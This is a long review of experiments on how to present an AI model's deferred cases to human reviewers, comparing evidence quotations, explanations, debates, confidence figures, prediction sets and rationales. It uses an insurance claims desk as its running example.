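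The researchers then compared ten conditions, with about 72 different people in each. One group had no help from the model. The others saw some combination of its search results, selected quotations, rationale, verdict and confidence. The quotations always came with the search results. In the debate condition, people saw two full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. Everyone could also search the web themselves.

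The table gives accuracy on the 280 sentences. Figures marked "about" are estimated from the averages and regression results that Jain and colleagues report.

| What people saw | Model right | Model wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | about 71% | about 65% | 68.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Verdict | about 78% or more | about 53–57% | about 68–71% |
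| Evidence and rationale | about 78% or more | about 53–57% | about 68–71% |
| Evidence, rationale and confidence | about 78% or more | about 53–57% | about 68–71% |
| Verdict and confidence | about 78% | about 53% | about 68% |
| Evidence, rationale and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Evidence, rationale, verdict and confidence | 84% | about 46% | about 69% |
| Debate | about 69% | about 59% | 64.9% |

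Evidence with search results was the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy. It added 8 points where the model was right and did no harm where the model was wrong, so it has no break-even model accuracy below which it would hurt overall. Adding the rationale and verdict produced a bigger gain of about 15 points where the model was right, but a loss of about 16 points where it was wrong.

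If the same changes held at the insurance desk, showing evidence alone would lead to about seven more correct decisions on the 90 claims the model gets right and no fewer on the 60 it gets wrong. Showing evidence with the rationale and verdict would lead to about 13 more correct decisions on the 90 claims and about 10 fewer on the 60.

The overall result for evidence is less secure than it looks in the table. Its p-value was 0.023, but the researchers compared each of nine displays with giving no help. If none of the nine had any effect, the chance of at least one difference this large would still be nearly one in five. The gain where the model was right is better supported, with a p-value of 0.009.

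Jain and colleagues suggest that quotations can be sound even when the verdict is wrong. In the experiment, each display came from a run that had reached the majority verdict, so when the model got a sentence wrong, people read quotations from a run that had reached the wrong verdict. They were still no less accurate than people without help, which supports this suggestion. Removing only the verdict and leaving the rationale in doesn't seem to have the same effect, probably because a rationale such as "two sources confirm this" reveals the verdict.

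Search results alone didn't help either, although people spent longer on them than on any other display. The benefit of the evidence display therefore came from the model's choice of quotations.

### From 280 sentences to the whole system

Jain and colleagues ran that display again with 264 people to see what evidence could do for the system as a whole, taking a majority vote on each deferred sentence. Individually, these people were right on 75.1% of the 280 deferred sentences, and the majority vote was right on 84.5%. The model decided the other 1,638 sentences and was right on about 92% of them.

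| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| Model alone | 87.7% |
| Model, with an unassisted majority on the 280 | 89.3% |
| Model, with an evidence-assisted majority on the 280 | 91.3% |

This is complementary performance, even though the model is better than people at the task overall. Evidence accounts for only part of the gain, since deferring to the majority vote of unassisted raters already gained 1.6 points over the model alone. For individual raters, the improvement from 67.3% to 73.3% on the deferred slice amounts to about 17 more sentences rated correctly, or 0.9 points on the whole set.

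Practice may explain some of the rest, because anyone from the earlier rounds could take part in this one. The researchers acknowledge that this could have raised accuracy. They also chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the system would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

### Practised raters gained nothing

A later round recruited from the same pool of people, who by then had more experience checking facts. About 471 took part in each condition. Without help, they were right on 74.1% of the 280 deferred sentences, up from 67.3% in the earlier round. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full display, with rationale, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

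The system as a whole showed the same pattern. When majority votes decided the deferred sentences, it reached 90.3% with no help for the people voting, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the full display.

An evidence display does part of the searching for people, so those who have learned to search well have less to gain from it. The full display is more worrying because it may have cancelled out what people learned with practice. People who saw it were right about 69% of the time in the earlier round and 70% in the later one, while people without help improved by nearly 7 points.

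Motivation may have an effect similar to practice. In a separate test, the researchers offered people a bonus of an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy. These people were 68.9% accurate without help and 72.4% accurate with evidence, a difference that was no longer significant. They still over-relied on the display that combined evidence, rationale and verdict.

Reviewers at the insurance desk handle claims every day, so evidence might help a new reviewer for a few weeks and then only add reading time. In the experiment, people took longer over each sentence with every type of display than without help. The desk could test this by hiding the evidence on a random sample of claims and comparing error rates with and without it.

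### Passages compared with explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had earlier compared evidence with explanations on claims that no model had deferred. The claims came from a game in which players tried to fool one another with statements they wrote based on Wikipedia. The researchers divided 80 online workers into five groups, and each worker judged 20 claims. Some saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, while others saw a verdict and explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same paragraphs.

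Overall, people were about equally accurate with passages (73%) and explanations (74%), compared with 59% for those who saw only the claim. They took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. The results differed when the researchers separated the claims ChatGPT got right from those it got wrong. The last column below recalculates the averages for a model that is right 60% of the time, as on the desk's deferred claims.

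| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Average if right on 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 56% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 69% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 66% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 69% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | 66% |

Explanations did about as well as passages in the experiment because ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims. They would do worse than passages on the cases a model defers, where it is less accurate. By these figures, an explanation is better than passages only if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. But with 16 people in each group, differences of 3 points in the last column could easily be due to chance.

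In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with a newer model and 162 people. Participants checked answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles about endangered animals. The researchers had deliberately made 30% of the answers wrong. One group saw the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and another saw an explanation from a language model. The first two rows below are calculated from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates.

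| | Full article | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Seconds per answer | 46 | 33 | 25 |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, because most of the answers were right and people with explanations accepted nearly all of them. If only 60% of the answers had been right, accuracy would have been about 83% with passages and 75% with explanations.

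The set-up put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers prompted the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. Explanations from a model that was free to disagree might have misled fewer people.

Irons and colleagues connect their result to older research on automation, which found that automating information gathering usually helps people, while automating the decision makes them worse at noticing errors. The experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Si and colleagues fit this pattern.

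### Arguments for both sides

A display can also sort evidence by the conclusion it supports. *Evaluative AI*, which the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023, replaces the recommendation with several hypotheses and the evidence for and against each. For the kitchen floor, the display would list the jump in water use under "sudden leak" and the corroded joint under "slow leak". *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) describes a version in which reviewers can dispute the weight of an item or add items of their own. The system in that version may also rank the hypotheses, and a ranking with "sudden leak" at the top is hard to distinguish from a verdict.

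Two-sided displays have so far reduced over-reliance without making people more accurate than evidence alone does. In the debate condition tested by Jain and colleagues, people were right on 64.9% of the deferred sentences, slightly fewer than with no help. The researchers note that the display was very long and that they hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, so people may have ignored it. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who saw arguments for both sides did much better than those who saw a single explanation when ChatGPT was wrong, but much worse when it was right.

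Unlike a sorted list of quotations, a debate between two model outputs can include facts that the language model invented to support the side it had to defend. One of the false claims in Si and colleagues' experiment was that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but repeated that he was third when arguing for it. Participants often chose whichever side seemed more convincing. A program can check that a quotation is genuine, as one did for Jain and colleagues, but it can't check an argument as easily.

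Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for effects that might not show up in accuracy figures. Their 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some received recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation. Accuracy was about the same in every group. People without recommendations took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

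The groups differed in how much evidence people needed before they answered "yes". Benk and Miller measured this with the *criterion* from signal detection theory:

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that people accepted, F is the share of absent themes that they accepted, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means that people accept both real and absent themes more readily. Compared with no help, recommendations lowered c by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Without a recommendation, the change was 0.09, which was not significant.

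If the same thing happened at the insurance desk, reviewers who saw recommendations would approve more claims, both valid and invalid. The total number of errors might not change. Whether the result is an improvement depends on how bad it is to pay an invalid claim compared with rejecting a valid one.

### What the model leaves out

A genuine quotation can mislead if the model omits another that contradicts it. Suppose the desk's display included the meter readings but left out the plumber's invoice. Everything on the screen would be true, and the reviewer would have good reason to pay a claim for a slow leak.

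Evidence may be missing most often in deferred cases. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten paragraphs contained all the evidence needed to check 81.5% of the claims. ChatGPT was right on 80.4% of those claims but 67.6% of the rest, and people's accuracy also fell when evidence was missing. A model that fails to find an important document is more likely to be wrong and, if its confidence reflects this, more likely to defer. The overall rate of incomplete evidence would then understate how often reviewers see it.

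People don't always notice the gap. Si and colleagues found that participants who read passages were more confident than those who read explanations, even when their answers were wrong. Irons and colleagues found signs that short passages work less well than the full article for answers that draw on several parts of it, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their participants also accepted fewer of these answers when shown passages instead of the full article. The researchers speculate that people may prefer to reject an answer when the passages are too short to confirm it. An insurance reviewer with this habit could deny valid claims.

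Jain and colleagues measured confidence as the share of 33 runs that reached the same verdict, which offers a partial remedy. At 61% confidence, about 13 runs reached the opposite verdict, and those runs may have selected different quotations. A display could include the best quotations from both groups. None of the ten conditions showed such quotations without the accompanying arguments.

### Whether people open the sources

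Showing evidence helps only if reviewers read it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. Some of the answers included links to sources, but 189 participants never clicked on one.

When the AI's answer was wrong, participants who clicked the links were right 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click them. Some of this difference may exist because careful people click more. Most of those who clicked still gave the wrong answer in these cases, although the sources were generally accurate. Several participants also wrote that just having links made an answer more credible.

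People read far more when the evidence is already in front of them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, with two documents available in the same window. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. The task may also have encouraged reading, since participants had to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

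An explanation beside the documents made people read less. Among participants who saw only the verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also had a written explanation. In this experiment the explanations didn't make people significantly more likely to accept wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues think this may be because the explanations referred to specific passages that people could check, but caution that checking would be harder with longer documents.

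Participants also judged the documents by their appearance. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. An insurance reviewer might give a column of meter readings more weight than a plumber's two handwritten words. The desk should therefore show where each item came from and keep the full invoice one click away.

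## The case for showing probabilities

A reviewer can read a probability in a few seconds. Reading evidence takes longer, and the reviewer still doesn't know how the model weighed it. The review desk can also check probabilities against outcomes and correct them if they are inaccurate, which is hard to do with quotations or reasons.

One objection to showing probabilities is that most systems defer cases because their confidence is low, so reviewers of deferred cases see one low number after another. The value of showing probabilities therefore depends on what else the display contains.

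### A figure, a breakdown or a set

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the kitchen floor claim is valid, a confidence figure (62%) and a full breakdown (62% valid, 38% not) carry the same information. They differ once there are more than two possible answers. Suppose the desk's model also estimates what caused the damage to a hallway floor. It could show any of these:

- a *confidence figure*, which covers only the likeliest answer: "sudden leak, 48%"
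- a *breakdown* over all the possible answers: "sudden leak 48%, slow leak 45%, overflowing washing machine 7%"
- a *prediction set*, a short list built to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time: "sudden leak or slow leak"

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, set out the theoretical case for showing the probability of each answer. Someone who knows no more about a case than the model does needs only calibrated probabilities for every answer to choose the best action, however serious each kind of mistake is. For example, an insurer that considers a wrongly denied claim three times as bad as a wrongly paid one should pay whenever the chance that the claim is valid is above 25%. If the insurer saw only the answer "not valid", it couldn't tell whether that chance was above 25%.

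Reviewers often know something the model doesn't, and they can use its probability as a starting point. A 62% chance is odds of about 1.6 to 1. If the plumber says something on the phone that is four times as likely when a claim is valid as when it isn't, the odds rise to about 6.5 to 1, or 87%. This works only for information the model didn't have. A percentage alone doesn't show what information the model used, so a reviewer who lowers the 62% because the invoice mentions a corroded joint may be double-counting an invoice the model already read.

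### Seven diagnoses and 302 clinicians

*Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), an early comparison of these displays, recruited 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists, trainee dermatologists or general practitioners. Participants viewed images of pigmented skin lesions in batches of 28 and chose one of seven diagnoses for each image, first alone and then with one kind of help.

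| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 63.6% | 5.6 seconds |
| Breakdown over the seven diagnoses | 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| Probability that the lesion was malignant | no gain | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images with known diagnoses | no gain | 16.5 seconds |

The times with help were measured when clinicians looked again at images they had already diagnosed, so the breakdown added 4.6 seconds rather than saving time.

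The malignancy figure failed because three of the seven diagnoses were malignant and four benign, so even a perfect figure would have left three or four candidates. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about confidence figures in general. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that the figure might suit a simpler decision, such as whether to take a biopsy. They didn't test a display with only the top diagnosis and its probability, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 13-point gain came from the other six probabilities.

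Much of the improvement in accuracy may have come from clinicians copying the classifier's top answer. Each batch contained four images of every diagnosis, and on such a mix the classifier alone would be right about 77.7% of the time, almost the same rate as clinicians who saw its probabilities. But the clinicians also paid attention to the rest of the list. They usually kept a diagnosis that differed from the classifier's only if it ranked second or third, and they switched more often when the classifier's top answer was far ahead of their own.

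With a further 155 participants, the researchers falsified some of the breakdowns so that a random wrong diagnosis came out on top. The median change in accuracy was a gain of 9.5% with genuine breakdowns and a loss of 6.3% with false ones, and clinicians at every level of experience did worse with the false ones. If these medians are treated as percentage points, showing breakdowns would break even when the model is right about 40% of the time, well below the desk's 60%. That is encouraging for deferral, but a random wrong diagnosis is probably easier to reject than a model's mistake on a hard case, which tends to look plausible. The researchers also left out lesions with ambiguous laboratory reports, which a deferring system would probably send to a person.

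### Better-placed trust without better decisions

Showing people a model's confidence can change when they follow the model without making their decisions more accurate. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation. The workers gave their own answer and then chose between it and the model's. Some also saw well-calibrated figures for how often the model was right about similar people, in the form "7 times out of 10".

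Workers who saw the model's confidence switched to its prediction more often when that confidence was above 80%, while workers who didn't see it switched about equally often at every level. Showing the confidence therefore helped people decide when to trust the model, but final accuracy was no higher.

Most workers already agreed with the model when it was confident, so there was little left to improve. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model, and were less accurate than it at every level of confidence. On average, they therefore had nothing to gain by relying on the model less when it was unsure. The experiment could also have missed a modest improvement because its 72 workers were spread over eight versions of the task.

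Figures above 80% had most of the effect on how often people followed the model, but the insurance desk's model decides claims in that range by itself. Figures between 50% and 80% made little difference, and every claim the desk's reviewers see falls in that range.

### Why the figure hardly separates deferred cases

The rule for deferring cases determines the range of probabilities a reviewer can see, which at the desk is 50% to 80%. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, every deferred sentence had a confidence of 62% or less, and adding the confidence figure to a display made little difference.

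Suppose the desk's model is 75% confident on 30 of the 150 deferred claims and about 56% confident on the other 120, which gives its average of 60%. Reviewers are right on 70% of both groups. They would do best by using the figure to follow the model on the 30 claims and ignoring it on the rest. They would then get 22.5 of the 30 right instead of 21, a gain of 1.5 claims in 150. Reviewers never see the claims with more useful figures, such as 95%. The gain could be larger if reviewers knew which claims they were guessing on.

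The figure can also mislead a reviewer who has already formed an opinion. One of the desk's reviewers who thinks "not valid" and then sees "valid, 62%" may take this as a reason to switch. But if the reviewer's and the model's errors are independent, their disagreement lowers the chance that the model is right to 41%, so the reviewer should keep their original answer.

Competitive trivia players had a similar difficulty. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams drawn from 23 experienced players answered a question, saw suggestions from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. When a team and an AI system disagreed, using the system's confidence to pick the right answer worked little better than chance. This was partly because the confidence scores were poorly calibrated, so a well-calibrated model might have done better.

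Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found the problem one step earlier, in the choice of which cases to defer. Across 1,586 questions on subjects from science to spotting deception, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Deferring by confidence raised accuracy by only 0.4 points over the model alone. If confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones across a whole dataset, it is unlikely to do so within the narrow band of cases that reviewers see.

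### What the other probabilities add

Two deferred claims with similar confidence can need very different work. For the hallway floor, the model's probabilities are 48%, 45% and 7%. For a stained ceiling, it gives 40% to storm damage and 20% each to a worn roof, a blocked gutter and condensation. A reviewer who saw only the top figures, 48% and 40%, would learn only that the model couldn't settle either claim.

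The breakdown for the hallway floor shows the reviewer one question to settle, whether the leak was sudden or slow. If a phone call to the plumber ruled out either one, the probability of the other would rise to about 87%. For the ceiling, though, ruling out the blocked gutter would raise the probability of storm damage only to 50%, so the reviewer would do better to send someone to look at the roof.

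The probabilities of the less likely causes can even reverse the decision. Suppose the policy covers storm damage but none of the other three causes. The most likely cause is then covered, but the claim is 60% likely to be invalid. A reviewer who saw only "storm damage, 40%" might well pay it.

Xu and colleagues tested something close to this on cases a system would defer. They took the 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini had the lowest confidence within each dataset and showed people its two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. On the questions used for testing, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were correct and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where they weren't. Because the explanations came with the answers, the experiment can't separate their effects. The model was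 also better than unaided people on these questions, which isn't true at the insurance desk.

The usefulness of a breakdown depends on the accuracy of its smaller probabilities, which are hard to get right. Hullman and colleagues note that the amount of data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of possible answers. A claims desk with 20 possible causes of damage is unlikely to have enough past claims to check whether causes given a 7% probability are correct about 7% of the time.

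### Building a prediction set

A prediction set promises less and needs less data. The usual way to build one is *split conformal prediction*, which works with any model that gives each answer a score. For a target of 90%, the desk could proceed like this:

1. It sets aside 99 past claims whose true causes it knows and which the model didn't see in training.
2. For each claim, it subtracts the probability that the model gave the true cause from 1. If the model gave the true cause 70%, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the truth surprised the model.
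3. It sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose this score is 0.85.
4. For a new claim, it lists every cause whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every cause with a probability of at least 15%.

For the hallway floor, the list is "sudden leak or slow leak". The list for the ceiling contains all four causes, and a longer list is itself a sign of doubt.

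The 90% comes from ranking the new claim's score among those of the 99 old claims. If the new claim comes from the same stream as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible ranks. At 90 of those ranks, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the list contains the true cause. This holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated. If they are poor, the lists get longer but still contain the true cause 90% of the time.

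The method is less useful for yes-or-no questions. With the same cut-off, the list for the kitchen floor claim would be "valid or not valid". *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) describes a model that used electrical signals from the uterus to predict premature birth. Its sets contained the true outcome close to 90% of the time, as intended, but 72.7% of them listed both outcomes. A set also doesn't show which answer is more likely, so when there are only two, showing 62/38 is more informative.

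### The guarantee on the deferred slice

The 90% is an average over all claims, but reviewers see only the ones the model defers. The model would defer only about 15 of the 99 claims in the example. The other 84 or so are mostly easy claims with low scores, which lower the cut-off. Out of 1,000 claims, the sets could contain the true cause for 810 of the 850 the model decides and for only 90 of the 150 it defers. That meets the 90% guarantee, but the reviewers' lists would omit the true cause 40% of the time.

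Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite a failure of this kind from drug discovery. The sets had a target error rate of 1%, but more than 30% of those for promising-looking compounds missed the true result. They propose calibrating only on past cases that the same selection rule would have picked. The desk's rule is a fixed pair of thresholds, so the 99 claims would come from those the model deferred in the past.

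It would have to wait for about 660 claims to collect them. It would also need to know what really caused the damage, because calibrating on reviewers' decisions would produce lists of what reviewers are likely to decide, including their mistakes. If it later moved the thresholds, it would have to choose the calibration claims again.

Calibrating on deferred claims also makes the lists longer. If the new cut-off were 0.95, the desk would list every cause with a probability of at least 5%, and the list for the hallway floor would include the washing machine. That list would include the right cause more often but give the reviewer no useful information. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that calibrating separately for easy and hard groups of cases made the sets for the hard groups larger and widened the gap between the groups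 in how much the sets helped people. They recommend aiming for sets of equal size across groups instead.

The guarantee sometimes holds on hard cases. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) used a version of the method that makes sets much larger when the model is unsure, and calibrated it on 25,000 images. The target was 95%, and even sets with more than 100 labels contained the right one 97% of the time. The desk can check whether the guarantee holds on its deferred claims by counting how often the sets for those claims contain the true cause.

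### How people use the sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial in which 450 people were asked to identify objects in briefly flashed photographs, emotions in online comments, or the type of thing a name referred to. Some had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set of answers. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but the conformal sets were shorter when the model was more certain.

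On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of three. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with the sets and 55.4% with the lists. The sets didn't consistently save time.

Deferral would remove much of this benefit, because the sets helped most when they contained a single answer, and a deferring system would decide most of those cases without a person. On two of the three tasks, the model's top answer alone was more accurate than people with sets. On the emotion task, it was right 67.2% of the time, so an organisation that wanted only accuracy would have used the model alone.

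The image-labeling experiment by Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues used cases more like deferred ones. Its 600 participants chose among 1,000 possible labels, and some of the images had heavy blur, frost or snow added. The model's calibration data included no images like these. The table shows accuracy on the hardest of them.

| What people saw | Sets of about 30 labels | Sets of about 91 labels |
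|---|---|---|
| No help | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Top answer with its score | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Top ten answers with scores | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Prediction set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

The sets did best on the first group of images but only matched having no help on the second. The single answer was harmful on both. But the model's top answer was wrong on 19 of these 20 images. The desk's model is right on 60% of deferred claims, so showing its top answer would do less damage. On distorted images that were easy for the model, the top answer did better than the set, with 89.6% accuracy compared with 79.5%.

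Designers also have to decide whether a reviewer may choose an answer that isn't on the list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports a large study in which people did better when they had to choose from the list. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains why. People who were free to choose other answers correctly answered some cases in which the list lacked the right answer, but they got more cases wrong in which the right answer was on the list.

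That result depends on how often the list contains the true cause. If the desk's lists did so on only 60% of deferred claims, reviewers who had to choose from them could be right at most 60% of the time. Reviewers do better than that without any help when they judge whether claims are valid. A desk should therefore check its lists on deferred claims before restricting reviewers to them.

### Learning to read a confidence figure

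All of these displays work better if people know how much to trust the numbers. Numbers that are too low can do harm, as can numbers that are too high. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports experiments in which an underconfident AI led people to disregard its advice, so the advice improved their accuracy less.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct such numbers themselves. Their 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw which colour an AI judged to have more dots and how confident it was, and guessed whether it was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. Participants found out the right answer after every guess. The table compares their accuracy in the first and last ten of 50 rounds.

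| The AI's confidence | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned within minutes to correct for numbers that were too high or too low. Reversed numbers were much harder to correct for, and 44% of the participants who saw them never learned to use them.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula for v, the chance a person gives the AI of being right when it reports confidence c:

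log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to changes in its confidence. After each round, both values shift in proportion to how far v was from what happened. A person with the average values for those who saw inflated numbers would at first take a reported 62% to mean about a 71% chance that the AI was right, but by the end would take it to mean about 37%.

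A reviewer of deferred cases would find this much harder to learn. In the experiment, the AI's confidence differed so much between right and wrong answers that a perfect observer could have told them apart 97% of the time. Deferred claims all have similar confidence levels, so a reviewer learns less from each outcome. The participants also got instant feedback, while an insurer may not discover for months, if ever, that it paid for a slow leak. Li and Steyvers expect delayed or missing feedback to make learning harder. Their experiment also lasted only one short session.

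A desk that records the outcomes of past deferred claims can correct the probabilities before anyone sees them. It should check the probabilities on the deferred claims only, not on all 1,000.

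## The case for showing the model's reasons

A reviewer who sees only a well-calibrated 62% on the kitchen floor claim doesn't know why the model favors paying. The rationale "Pay. Water use jumped on the day the policyholder reported the leak" gives a fact and the conclusion the model draws from it, and the reviewer can question both.

A rationale reveals the model's verdict, so it can mislead reviewers as well as help them. The desk would gain almost nothing at the switching rates Berger and colleagues found for AI advice. However, reasons may help reviewers better judge when to switch, because a weak argument may be easier to spot than a wrong answer given without reasons.

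### Scores for each part of the file

One kind of rationale is a list of numbers showing how much each input raised or lowered the model's score. A common method, SHAP, finds them by running the model with and without each input. Suppose the desk does this with the meter readings and the plumber's invoice:

| What the model sees | Score for "valid" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Meter readings only | 0.74 |
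| Invoice only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.62 |

The readings add 0.24 if the model gets them first and 0.32 if it already has the invoice, so SHAP gives them the average, +0.28. The invoice lowers the score by 0.20 or 0.12, depending on the order, and gets −0.16. The contributions add up to the model's score:

0.50 + 0.28 − 0.16 = 0.62

Ten inputs have over three million possible orders, so software usually estimates the averages. It also has to replace missing inputs, often with values from other claims, which can create combinations that no real file would contain.

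For images, the scores are shown as a heatmap. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) made heatmaps for visual puzzles by blacking out one small square at a time and measuring how much the model's score for its chosen answer changed. They recorded the size of each change but not its direction, so a bright patch could be evidence for or against the answer.

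### Highlighted passages

In a long document, a system can show the model's rationale by highlighting the words that most influenced the model. These highlights can look just like an evidence display, which contains quotations that help the reviewer decide, whether or not they influenced the model.

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, use two measures of that influence. If x is the whole document, R the highlighted words and p the model's confidence in its original verdict, then

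sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(R))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(x) − p(x without R))

Suppose the desk's model is 62% confident in "pay" when given the whole file, 59% when given only the highlighted words, and 52% when given everything else. Sufficiency is then 0.97 and comprehensiveness 0.10. High values on both mean that the highlighted words can nearly replace the file and that the model's confidence falls without them.

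The researchers compared two ways of choosing the words. MaRC searches for a mask that hides as much of the text as possible while preserving the verdict. ISR tries several scoring methods and passage lengths, and keeps the passage whose removal changes the model's output most.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can also write its reasons as ordinary text. It may work through the case before answering, which researchers call a *chain of thought*, or justify its answer afterwards. Many recent models produce a long chain of thought and then a much shorter answer for the user, so a reviewer may see only the answer.

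The designer's instructions determine what kind of reasons the model gives. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues asked for three or four lines of logic behind the best choice. For a set of logic questions, they asked for a sentence or two on every answer option. The first format provides support for the model's answer, while the second also gives readers information about the other options if they reject that answer.

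### What reviewers could do with reasons

In *Towards Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Men and Noble (2024) point out that clinicians often rely on colleagues for both recommendations and reasoning, and that existing deferral systems offer neither. Their system gives the main reason for a diagnosis, the main reason against it, and a probability.

In one example, a model judges whether a patient has foraminal stenosis, a narrowing of the opening through which a nerve leaves the spine. The model puts the probability at 60%. Its reason in favour is that the radiologist's report describes such a narrowing, and its reason against is that the report never uses the term "foraminal stenosis" at that level of the spine. A reader who knows what the term means can dismiss the second reason and be much more confident than the model. The reader could not have told from the 60% alone that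 the doubt was about wording.

A reviewer at the insurance desk might find a faulty step in the same way. If the plumber ran the taps to test the repair on the day of the report, the jump in water use isn't evidence of when the leak began. Another reviewer might not have thought to check the meter readings, and after seeing the rationale would check them on the next pipe claim too. The jump could also be useful when the verdict is wrong. A joint that had dripped for months might have burst that day, and the date would help the reviewer separate old damage from new.

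A reviewer who finds a faulty step in the model's reasons has grounds to doubt the verdict only if the verdict actually depended on that step. The reviewer can still learn where to look, or pick up a useful date, from any stated fact that is true and relevant, even if the verdict did not depend on it.

### Guided deferral in spinal reports

Banerjee and colleagues, who proposed guidance without verdicts, wanted a person to make every decision. Strong and colleagues object that this brings back the workload and fatigue that deferral is meant to reduce. In their *guided deferral*, the model decides the clear cases and sends the rest to a person, along with its reasoning.

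The system reads radiologists' reports on scans of the lower back and judges which of three kinds of narrowing are present at each of six levels of the spine. Hospitals may be unwilling to send such reports to an outside company, so the researchers wanted a model that could run on an ordinary graphics card. They had a larger model write answers with reasons and trained a smaller one on them. A program rejected badly formed answers and allowed the larger model up to ten wrong tries at a diagnosis, then accepted the next one even if it was wrong.

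In a pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers, none of them working as clinicians, reviewed the 30 most uncertain of 540 test cases. Participants first learned about the disorders, saw how well the model had done on other cases, and went through four worked examples. They then gave their own answer to each case. If their answer differed from the model's, they saw the model's reasons and could change their answer; otherwise, they moved on.

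All 20 participants were more accurate with guidance than without it, and the difference was statistically significant. As a group, they also did better than the model alone, a result known as complementary performance. Strong and colleagues chart the accuracies but give no figures, so the size of the gain is unclear. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2025), the version they presented at a major AI conference, also describes the study as a pilot.

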